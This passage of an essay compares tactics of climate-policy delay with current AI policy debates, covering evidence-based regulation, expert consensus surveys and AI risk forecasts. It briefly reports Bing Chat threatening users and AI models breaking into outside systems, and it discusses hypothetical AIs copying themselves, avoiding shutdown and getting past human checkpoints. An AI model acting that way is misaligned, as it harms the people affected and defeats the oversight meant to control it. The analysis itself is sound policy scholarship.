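- recruit and train five scientists who were new to the debate to speak to the media;
- spend $5 million over at least two years on a "data center" that would offer an alternative to the IPCC;
- pay for research to "fill gaps in climate science", for example a complete critique of the IPCC's work;
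- give schools materials that would "begin to erect a barrier" against future measures like Kyoto.

To track progress, the group suggested using opinion surveys, the share of news articles that questioned climate science, and the number of talk-show appearances by sceptical scientists. By these measures, the campaign would have succeeded if more people had come to believe that climate science was very uncertain, even if research had reduced the uncertainty. The document is a draft, and it is unclear how much of it the group carried out, so it is better evidence of what the group intended than of what it achieved.

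Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice before the 2002 elections. CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy* quotes his warning that voters would change their views if they believed scientists had settled the question. He therefore advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", though he acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against them. Both Luntz and the petroleum institute's group had a reason to talk about science instead of economics. Luntz considered economic arguments the least effective with ordinary voters, and the group feared that such arguments made the country look selfish. In 2019 Luntz told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

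### Arguments for delay

In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) classify the arguments of people who accept that the climate is changing but want little or nothing done about it. They drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it using news reports and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. Each of the 12 arguments gives a discouraging answer to one of four questions. The table's last column gives similar arguments from the AI debate, which Lamb and colleagues did not study.

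| Question | Climate arguments | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility? | Consumers should change their habits; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we cut | Chinese companies will overtake American ones that slow down |
| Are large changes necessary? | Technology will solve it; the fuel industry is part of the solution; we are already leading; voluntary measures are enough | Companies' own safety policies are enough |
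| Is it worth the cost? | Climate policy hurts the poor; it threatens living standards; we must not risk losing public support | Rules will crush start-ups and delay new medicines |
| Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late | Nobody can stop AI |

Lamb and colleagues do not include "we need more research" among their 12 delay arguments. They treat denial of the science as a separate strategy, and most of the 1998 plan fits that category. Boskin's argument belongs under cost, and Bush's list of existing policies resembles the claim that a country is already leading. A call for research can therefore support quite different reasons for waiting, and labelling it a delay argument does not show which reason someone is giving.

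Labeling a claim a delay argument also does not show that the person making it is insincere. Lamb and colleagues write that delay arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Critics replied that a list of arguments leaves out who is speaking and in what setting. This matters because a worried miner and a mining lobbyist can say the same thing. Lamb and Mattila (2025) took up this problem in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, which reviews possible ways to judge when someone means to delay policy.

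### California's bill SB 1047

The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" became common in 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill. The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Most of the large AI companies opposed the bill. Legislators passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

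Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, argued that it addressed dangers nobody had observed. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote with several colleagues that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science", but that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

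Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, agreed that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur build a biological weapon, but said such a law is meant to prevent this from ever happening. It recommended "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take specific precautions if a model proves to have a specific dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the company will not release it until determined users reliably fail to get that advice. Companies would have to test their models and plan ahead, but the restrictions would start only when evidence of the ability appeared.

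SB 1047 worked roughly this way, because it let companies write their own commitments and then held them to those commitments. That made it closer to an evidence-based law than its critics suggested. Newsom made the stronger objection that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a model close to the best American ones had cost less than $6 million.

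### Biases in the evidence, and 15 ways to get more

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government that waits for evidence will wait longest for evidence of some of the worst risks. They give six reasons why the available evidence is lopsided:

1. **Companies choose what to disclose.** In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.
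2. **Some effects are hard to measure.** It is easy to check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements but harder to find subtle prejudice in its associations. Some tests of harmlessness turn out to measure mostly how capable a model is.
3. **Unprecedented events leave no data.** The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and the record of success led engineers to neglect warnings.
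4. **Researchers come from a few countries and groups.** They may overlook harms that matter elsewhere, such as caste prejudice in India.
5. **Researchers value performance.** An analysis of 100 influential papers found that they mentioned technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics.
6. **Industry pays for much of the research.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

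*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some time worked for or received money from large technology companies. These ties could bias research, but they do not show that any particular result is wrong. Bias can also make AI look more dangerous. A researcher who wants attention has a reason to publish an alarming result, and AI companies also fund much of the research on catastrophic risk.

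Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess who made three similar statements about insufficient evidence. The statements came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer writing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren's group in 2024. The exercise shows that the argument is old, but not that Lofgren was wrong, since people also use these words when the evidence really is weak. Hiscott notes that the tobacco comparison is also limited because some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own products.

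Their proposal rests on a distinction between two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. A process rule governs how they go about it, as a labelling rule makes a food company list its ingredients. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules immediately, since these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals:

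- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks (1).
- Developers would register their most advanced models (2) and document each model's basic features and intended behaviour (3).
- They would assess the risks themselves (4), have an independent party do so too (5), and report how they plan to reduce the risks (6).
- They would monitor the effects of released models (7) and document their security (8), computing power (9) and shutdown procedures (10).
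- Regulators would see all these documents, and the public would see edited versions (11).
- Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors (12).
- Developers would label AI-generated content (13) and report serious incidents (15), and the law would protect whistleblowers (14).

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these goals and partly met five. The United States had an AI institute and partial proposals for two more goals. No country or bloc they examined had given courts the power to compare documents.

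Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A company that must record these dangers for outsiders to read has more reason to reduce them. Casper and colleagues admit that the documents could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators.

They are less convincing about the burden. They call the harm from some unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which is fair for a registration form. But an independent assessment can take months, and letting courts compare companies would change who wins lawsuits, so these process rules need their own justification.

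### The case for waiting, and a partial agreement

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make rules that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposed next steps too vague for anyone to tell when they were complete. They also complained that five of the 17 had undisclosed links to companies that AI rules could affect.

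In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-writers, some of them new, published a fuller position in the journal *Science*, this time with a statement of their outside interests. They want rules to be based on evidence and to help produce more of it. They acknowledge that tobacco and oil companies used demands for evidence to prevent regulation. They also point out that health officials usually want trials or observational data as evidence, while economic officials also accept forecasts and theory. This difference matters a great deal for loss of control, which has a developed theory behind it but no equivalent of a clinical trial.

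Bommasani's group wants governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies publicly disclose their safety practices, and track harm after release. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. Most of this matches what Casper and colleagues want. The two groups differ more over rules that apply above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on such thresholds, while Casper and colleagues think they may be the only practical choice until governments can evaluate models well.

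Defenders of waiting give three main reasons. The first is that early rules can be wrong. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared. The second is that early rules can add paperwork and delay useful products or keep them off the market. The third is that early rules can be hard to undo, because agencies rarely close themselves and large companies that have paid to comply may welcome a rule that keeps out smaller ones.

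Some defenders also doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" of the risk from artificial general intelligence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computers. Marginal risk is useful to know, since a model that only provides information already available in a library adds little danger, but someone has to decide what to do while researchers work it out.

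### When waiting is worth it

Economists use "value of information" to mean how much better a decision is expected to be if one waits to learn more first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will cause a loss of 100, which a rule costing 4 would prevent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so adopting the rule now is better than never acting.

Waiting may be better still. Suppose that research will give a definite answer at no cost, but that delay makes a share d of the loss unavoidable. In nine cases out of ten the danger does not exist, and nobody pays anything. In the tenth, the government pays 4 for the rule and also suffers a loss of 100d. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (4 + 100d), or 0.4 + 10d, which is less than 4 when d is below 0.36. If delay makes a tenth of the loss unavoidable, waiting costs 1.4 and is clearly right, but if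 it makes half of the loss unavoidable, waiting costs 5.4 and is a mistake.

Research does not always produce an answer in time. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose the government acts anyway if it does not. The expected cost of waiting is then q × 0.4 + (1 − q) × 4 + 10d, which is less than the cost of 4 for acting now when d is below 0.36q. If the government instead does nothing without an answer, waiting is much worse. Even if delay itself did no harm, waiting would then have a lower expected cost than acting now only if the answer had more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in time.

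| Assumption | Waiting is cheaper if d is below |
|---|---|
| The answer is certain to arrive in time | 0.36 |
| It has a 50% chance, and the government acts anyway if it does not arrive | 0.18 |
| It has a 50% chance, and the government does nothing if it does not arrive | waiting is never cheaper |
| The answer is certain, but a rule made today would prevent only 60% of the loss | 0.76 |
| The answer is certain, and repealing an early rule would save half its cost if the danger is not real | 0.18 |

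The fourth row represents the argument that early rules can be wrong. If a badly informed rule leaves 40% of the loss in place, acting now has an expected cost of 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8, and it makes sense to wait much longer. The last row represents a reply to the argument that rules are hard to undo. A law that expires unless legislators renew it costs less if the danger turns out not to be real, which lowers the expected cost of acting early.

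The example also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A government that decides never to pay 4 to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the chance of the danger were below 4%, so it is still relying on an estimate of the risk, even if it doesn't state one.

In the climate case, d starts small and grows. Carbon dioxide rose by about 7 parts per million between 1990 and 1995, compared with 74 between the pre-industrial era and 1990. Watkins's five-year wait would therefore have been defensible if a decision had followed. But by 2025 the concentration had risen by about 73 parts per million since the conference, roughly as much as in the whole period before it. For loss of control, nobody knows d. It could be small if minor incidents give people time to react, or close to 1 if the first clear proof is a system that nobody can stop.

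### Telling inquiry from delay

The calculation suggests four things to look for in a call for more research. The first is funding, because unfunded research is unlikely to produce an answer in time. The second is a deadline, which limits the harm from delay and forces a decision if no answer comes. The third is a stated trigger, meaning a finding that would lead to action, because research has no value for a decision it cannot change. The fourth is required disclosure, which matters when companies hold the evidence. Transformer applies the third test to AI, arguing that people who truly want evidence-based rules should name concrete triggers.

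The table applies the tests to the 1990 research law and to the 2025 proposals of Bommasani's group.

| Test | Global Change Research Act | Bommasani's group |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, $3.7 billion for the programme by late 1993 | Calls for long-term research but names no sum |
| Deadline | For plans and assessments, but not for a decision | None |
| Trigger | None | Recommends "if-then" rules but leaves them to future work |
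| Required disclosure | Findings go to Congress and federal agencies; nothing from companies | Yes, from large AI companies to governments and the public |

The 1990 U.S. law provided money for research but did not specify which findings would trigger action. The first national assessment it required was due by 1994 but came out in 2000, and the second followed only after a federal court ruled in 2007 that the government had broken the law. The law also forbade using the research programme as a reason for delay, but this could not make a reluctant government act. In 1995, when Watkins's five years were up, the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The United States still adopted no binding limit, and its carbon dioxide emissions grew by about a sixth over the decade.

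The law set up a genuine inquiry but did not tie it to any decision. The 1998 oil industry plan had a budget and a timetable, but it treated continued uncertainty as the goal. Walker's group would pass the first two tests if they were applied carelessly, so the purpose of the money also matters.

Bommasani's group does best on disclosure, which is probably the most important test for AI because companies hold so much of the evidence. The group asks for rules that many companies would rather avoid, which is a reason to think it is sincere. But a government could adopt all its recommendations, learn that a model is dangerous and still have no duty to act.

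After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including three who later signed the *Science* article. California's wait ended in September 2025, when he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The law is mostly a process law of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend, and it does not specify which abilities or incidents should lead to restrictions on a model. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, no American law stated what restrictions should follow.

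## How far experts agree, and how that has been measured (climate from 2004, AI from 2016)

A call to wait for more research is easier to defend if experts disagree. Frank Luntz relied on this in 2002, when he advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty. From 2004, researchers responded by counting how many scientists accepted that people were warming the planet. Among climate specialists, the share has been 90% or more. Surveys of AI researchers have found no such agreement about the risk of catastrophe. In the largest one, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and many gave far higher or lower figures.

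### Counting climate papers and climate scientists

Naomi Oreskes, the historian who later studied ExxonMobil's record, made the first widely cited count in 2004. She reviewed 928 abstracts of journal articles on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003. None rejected the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. By her count, 75% accepted it explicitly or implicitly. The rest dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position.

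Oreskes's 75% figure depends on her decision to count papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to limit it, as implicit acceptance. John Cook, founder of the website Skeptical Science, and a team later rated almost the same set of papers using a stricter rule. They classed only 28% as endorsing a human cause but also found no rejections, so Oreskes's finding that no papers rejected it is more reliable than her 75% figure.

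For a study published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute survey, and 3,146 did so, nine-tenths of them at American institutions. Of those who responded, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing average global temperatures. Agreement rose with expertise, from 47% among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, to 97% among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change. That last group was small, and 75 of the 77 who answered the question agreed.

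In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey ten years later. Of 153 independently confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said the Earth was getting warmer mostly because of human activity. Agreement among meteorologists had risen from 64% to 91%.

The best-known count is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by Cook and his volunteers. They found 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Two people rated each abstract without seeing who had written it. They disagreed about a third of the time at first, then compared their reasons, and a third person settled the remaining cases. Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of the warming. Of the 4,014 that addressed it, 97.1% endorsed a human cause, 1.9% rejected it and 1% called it uncertain.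 Cook's team also asked the scientists to rate their own papers, based on the full text. A smaller share of these papers took no position, and 97.2% of those that took one endorsed a human cause.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, looked for dissent in newer research. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012, removed those that were not about climate science, and found that four of the remaining 2,718 rejected a human cause. They then wrote a program to score all 88,125 papers on words typical of sceptical ones, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the 1,000 with the highest scores, of which only 28 were sceptical.

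### The proposition, and Tol's objection

These studies did not all test the same claim.

| Study | What it counted | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 abstracts | Greenhouse gases probably caused most of the recent warming | 75% accepted, none rejected |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 77 climate specialists | Human activity is a significant factor | 97% agreed |
| Cook's team, 2013 | 4,014 abstracts that addressed the cause | People are causing global warming | 97% endorsed |
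| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 papers | People are causing global warming | 4 rejected |
| Myers and colleagues | 153 climate experts | The warming is mostly due to human activity | 98.7% agreed |

In the 2013 count, only 64 abstracts explicitly stated that people had caused most of the warming, and nine that they had caused less than half. The others that endorsed a human cause did not specify how much people had contributed. So people who cite the 97% as agreement that humans are the main cause claim more than most of those abstracts stated, although the survey by Myers and colleagues supports the stronger claim. None of the five studies measured agreement on how dangerous the warming will be or what governments should do about it.

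The economist Richard Tol made the most detailed criticism of Cook's study in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He objected that the sample contained many irrelevant papers, such as those on carbon taxes that mention human-caused warming without testing whether it is happening. When Tol separated the papers by subject, endorsement was about 99% among those on the effects of warming and ways to reduce it, but 93 to 94% among those on methods and ancient climates, which are closer to the question of cause. He also estimated that correcting the raters' mistakes would lower the overall figure to 91%. But he had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause, and objected only that Cook had failed to demonstrate it.

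Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, showed that the 91% came from Tol's faulty assumption that raters' mistakes followed the same pattern in every category. Because the "no position" category was so large, this assumption turned about 300 of its abstracts into rejections, nearly quadrupling the number of rejections that the raters had seen at any stage. The figure stayed at 97% when calculated with the raters' actual pattern of mistakes.

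The reply refutes the 91% figure but doesn't resolve Tol's point about irrelevant papers. That point makes little practical difference, because agreement was 93% even in the subject group where it was lowest.

Researchers also disagree about how to count papers that take no position. Lynas and colleagues get 99.85% agreement if they count these papers as accepting the consensus, and 99.5% if they leave them out. They prefer the first method because a scientist who doubted the cause of warming would be unlikely to keep publishing on its effects without mentioning the doubt. In *Consensus on consensus* (2016), Cook, Oreskes and colleagues criticise counting papers with no position as failing to endorse the consensus. They argue that, by that rule, geologists would have no consensus on plate tectonics, because few papers explicitly affirm it.

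The public did not know how far scientists agreed. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey in which only 27% of American adults thought that almost all scientists blamed human activity for climate change. The oil industry's 1998 plan had aimed to create this kind of doubt.

### Asking AI researchers for odds

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and, in autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier.

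Small changes in wording had large effects. When Grace's team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast and worked one out from the question's wording.

The same problem affects the figures on catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Other respondents were asked the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

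Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

Participants in forecasting panels explain their estimates and argue with each other. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

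The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The best candidate was an evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected even this to close only a small part of the gap. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30% for extinction or a drastic fall in human well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which is what a government most needs to know when deciding whether to act now.

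In 2025 the institute started surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts. On average, they gave a 23% chance that AI would progress very rapidly by 2030, to the point of doing years of research in days or weeks. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. All these estimates predate the incidents of July 2026, so the same people may now think differently.

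### Field's survey of why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

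Field took nine common opinions from 42 interviews with AI researchers and asked respondents to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The table shows six of these opinions.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
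| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The answers tended to fall into two sets, which Field calls world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that they can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and want more caution. These are correlations, and Field does not count how many people belong to each group. The groups must overlap, because if 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks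 are overstated, at least 20% think both.

Many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. Only 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. 23% knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) that well, and 21% knew instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources). Only 8% were familiar with "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Field writes in the study's summary that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but this understates how many had. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or knew nothing about it beyond having heard of it.

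Respondents who knew more about AI safety research also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

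The evidence for that explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field's experiment also counts against the explanation. Respondents read either a passage warning about technology, such as one by Stuart Russell on alignment, or a news article that did not mention catastrophe, and then rated the statements again. The readings did not significantly change their ratings. One short passage is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if ignorance were the main cause of doubt.

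### Why the 97% and the 5% cannot be compared directly

The climate studies measured agreement about the cause of warming that thermometers had already recorded. An AI researcher who answers 5% is forecasting an event that has never happened, involving machines that nobody has built yet. The researchers' answers also vary widely, so a median of 5% does not mean that they agree on that figure. Nor does it mean that they think AI is safe, since an engineer who gave a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing would not recommend it.

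A fairer comparison would be with forecasts of the harm from warming, on which climate experts have disagreed widely. In 1994 William Nordhaus published a survey in which he asked 19 experts, mainly economists and natural scientists, how much income the world would lose if it warmed by 3°C by 2090. Their best estimates ranged from nothing to about a fifth of world output, and the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times those of mainstream economists. Governments had signed the UN climate convention two years earlier, so they did not need experts to agree on the damage before accepting that there was a problem.

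Deciding whose opinion should count is also harder for AI than for climate. Doran and Zimmerman could treat climate specialists as better informed than geologists who search for ore, and the specialists agreed more. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most concerned, but many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Engineers who build AI know more about current systems, but they have a financial interest in continuing to build them. Tol suspected a similar self-selection among people who study the effects of warming, but climate scientists had physical measurements that could prove them wrong.

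### Who the dissenters are

Climate dissenters were a small minority of publishing specialists. Lynas and colleagues list 31 sceptical papers, several of which attribute the warming to the Sun, cosmic rays or natural fluctuations. If these explanations were right, nearly everyone else in the field would have made the same mistake.

Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, who now warn of catastrophe. LeCun puts its probability below 1%. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his main argument. LeCun says that people want to control resources and influence others because evolution gave them those drives, and that there is no reason to build them into machines. He adds that a robot that destroyed everything in its way to fetch coffee would need designers who were both brilliant and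 "extremely stupid and careless". The usual reply is that instrumental convergence would produce such drives without anyone building them in. Both arguments are about how future systems will develop, so neither side can settle the dispute with existing measurements like Keeling's record of carbon dioxide.

LeCun is not the only sceptic. Yampolskiy also describes a panel that the main American association for AI research set up in 2009 to consider AI's long-term dangers. Its members were on the whole sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel shows that concern was a minority position among leading AI researchers as recently as 2009, though its members were judging a future that then looked much further away.

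Another group of dissenters accepts much of what the alarmed researchers say about AI's progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the effects on society to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and increasing resilience to whatever goes wrong.

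They are more like Thomas Schelling, who in 1983 accepted the physicists' forecasts but saw less need to hurry, than like the scientists who blamed the Sun for warming. Both arguments are weakest on the question of speed. Slow institutions delay a technology's benefits, but they may also delay defences against its harms, and an AI system that escaped control would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

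### Whether "denial" is a fair word

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, argues for borrowing the word "denial" from the climate debate. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He argues that AI developers, like tobacco and oil companies, have money and careers at stake, and that denial can delay precautions until it is too late. He adds that somebody could build a harmful AI on purpose, so even people who dismiss the risk of accidents have no grounds for calling the technology safe. He concludes that developers should bear the burden of proof.

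He calls denying the risks of existing systems "pure denialism", but he considers doubt about future superintelligence to be scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. Most doubt about extinction therefore counts as scepticism under his distinction.

The definition of denial also requires a consensus, which Yampolskiy does not establish. He points to open letters with thousands of signatures and to new safety research centres, which show that many experts are worried but not what share of them. In the same paper, he writes that AI safety began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, and that a vote cannot settle a question of fact. He is right that majorities can be mistaken, but he cannot then accuse people of denial for disagreeing with one.

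Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, instead define a denialist as someone who dismisses the dangers altogether, and a sceptic as someone who accepts that AI could do harm but doubts how much. This distinction is more useful and would clearly place Kapoor and his co-writers among the sceptics. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy then sort the sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume the arguments are wrong before examining them.

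Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the arguments one premise at a time. They noticed that critics had mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote out three popular arguments in formal steps and tested each one:

- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, as did Hoes and Gilardi in their experiments.
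- **Human frailty.** AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so it is enough to guard against those. They reply that guarding against the right failings may itself require studying extreme scenarios. If every possible disaster counts as human failure, the argument is true but tells nobody what to do.
- **Checkpoints.** A superintelligence would need people to supply power and chips, so people would have many chances to stop it. They reply that it could hack, persuade or copy itself past the later checkpoints. Stopping earlier would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

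They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to neglect existential risk. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning. Its main limit is that the reply about later checkpoints assumes a machine with nearly unlimited cunning. People who make the checkpoints argument grant that such a machine could exist, so the reply is fair to them. But it does not answer people who doubt that anyone will build one, or LeCun, who doubts that it would want to resist.

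Much of the opposition to climate science can fairly be called "denial" because the opponents rejected a well-tested finding, and some of them, like the Global Climate Coalition, had been told by their own advisers that it was sound. The word would also fit someone who insisted that AI models had never broken into outside systems, since the companies have admitted that this happened. It does not fit doubt that AI will cause human extinction, because researchers who have studied the question for years still give estimates from below 1% to 99%, and no measurement yet shows which of them are wrong.

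## Failed dated predictions and how they were used against both warnings

People who warn about AI or the climate have sometimes predicted events by a certain date, and critics collect the predictions that failed. Nobody can yet check AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe in this way. In 2007 a researcher forecast that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2013, but it did not. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Critics also repeat false stories, such as the claim that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. Published climate models have forecast global temperature well, and people who doubted AI have also made bad predictions.

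### How to score a dated claim

The first step in judging a failed prediction is to find the original words and who said them. A specialist who publishes a paper has to state a method, which other specialists can criticize. A remark to a reporter gets no such check, and an editor may make it sound more certain in the headline. If the remark turns out to be wrong, it counts against the speaker but not much against the field.

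The claim may also be conditional. A projection is a claim that B will happen by a certain year if A happens, while a prophecy is a claim that B will happen, with no condition. If A never happens, the absence of B does not refute the projection. A warning can fail as a prophecy because it persuaded people to act and they prevented B.

The speaker's confidence matters too. "Could" may mean a 5% chance, and a forecaster who gives a median date thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will come later. Forecasters commonly score a stated probability as (p − r)², where p is the probability and r is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 95% forecast scores 0.9025.

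Even a confident claim is hard to score unless it has a deadline and a measure that both sides would accept.

### Four climate predictions

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) looked for papers from 1965 to 1979 about influences on the climate over the following decades or century. They classified 7 papers as pointing to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 as neutral. By 1983 the warming papers had 2,043 citations and the cooling papers had 325. The warming and cooling categories are equally broad. For example, a paper that only calculated the effect of dust could count as a cooling paper.

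Scientists studied cooling because the northern hemisphere had cooled since the 1940s, and smoke and dust might explain it. In the boldest cooling paper, published in 1971, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider estimated that quadrupling the particles in the air might trigger an ice age. They wrote only that such an increase could not be ruled out. Critics soon found errors in the paper, and Schneider helped to correct them.

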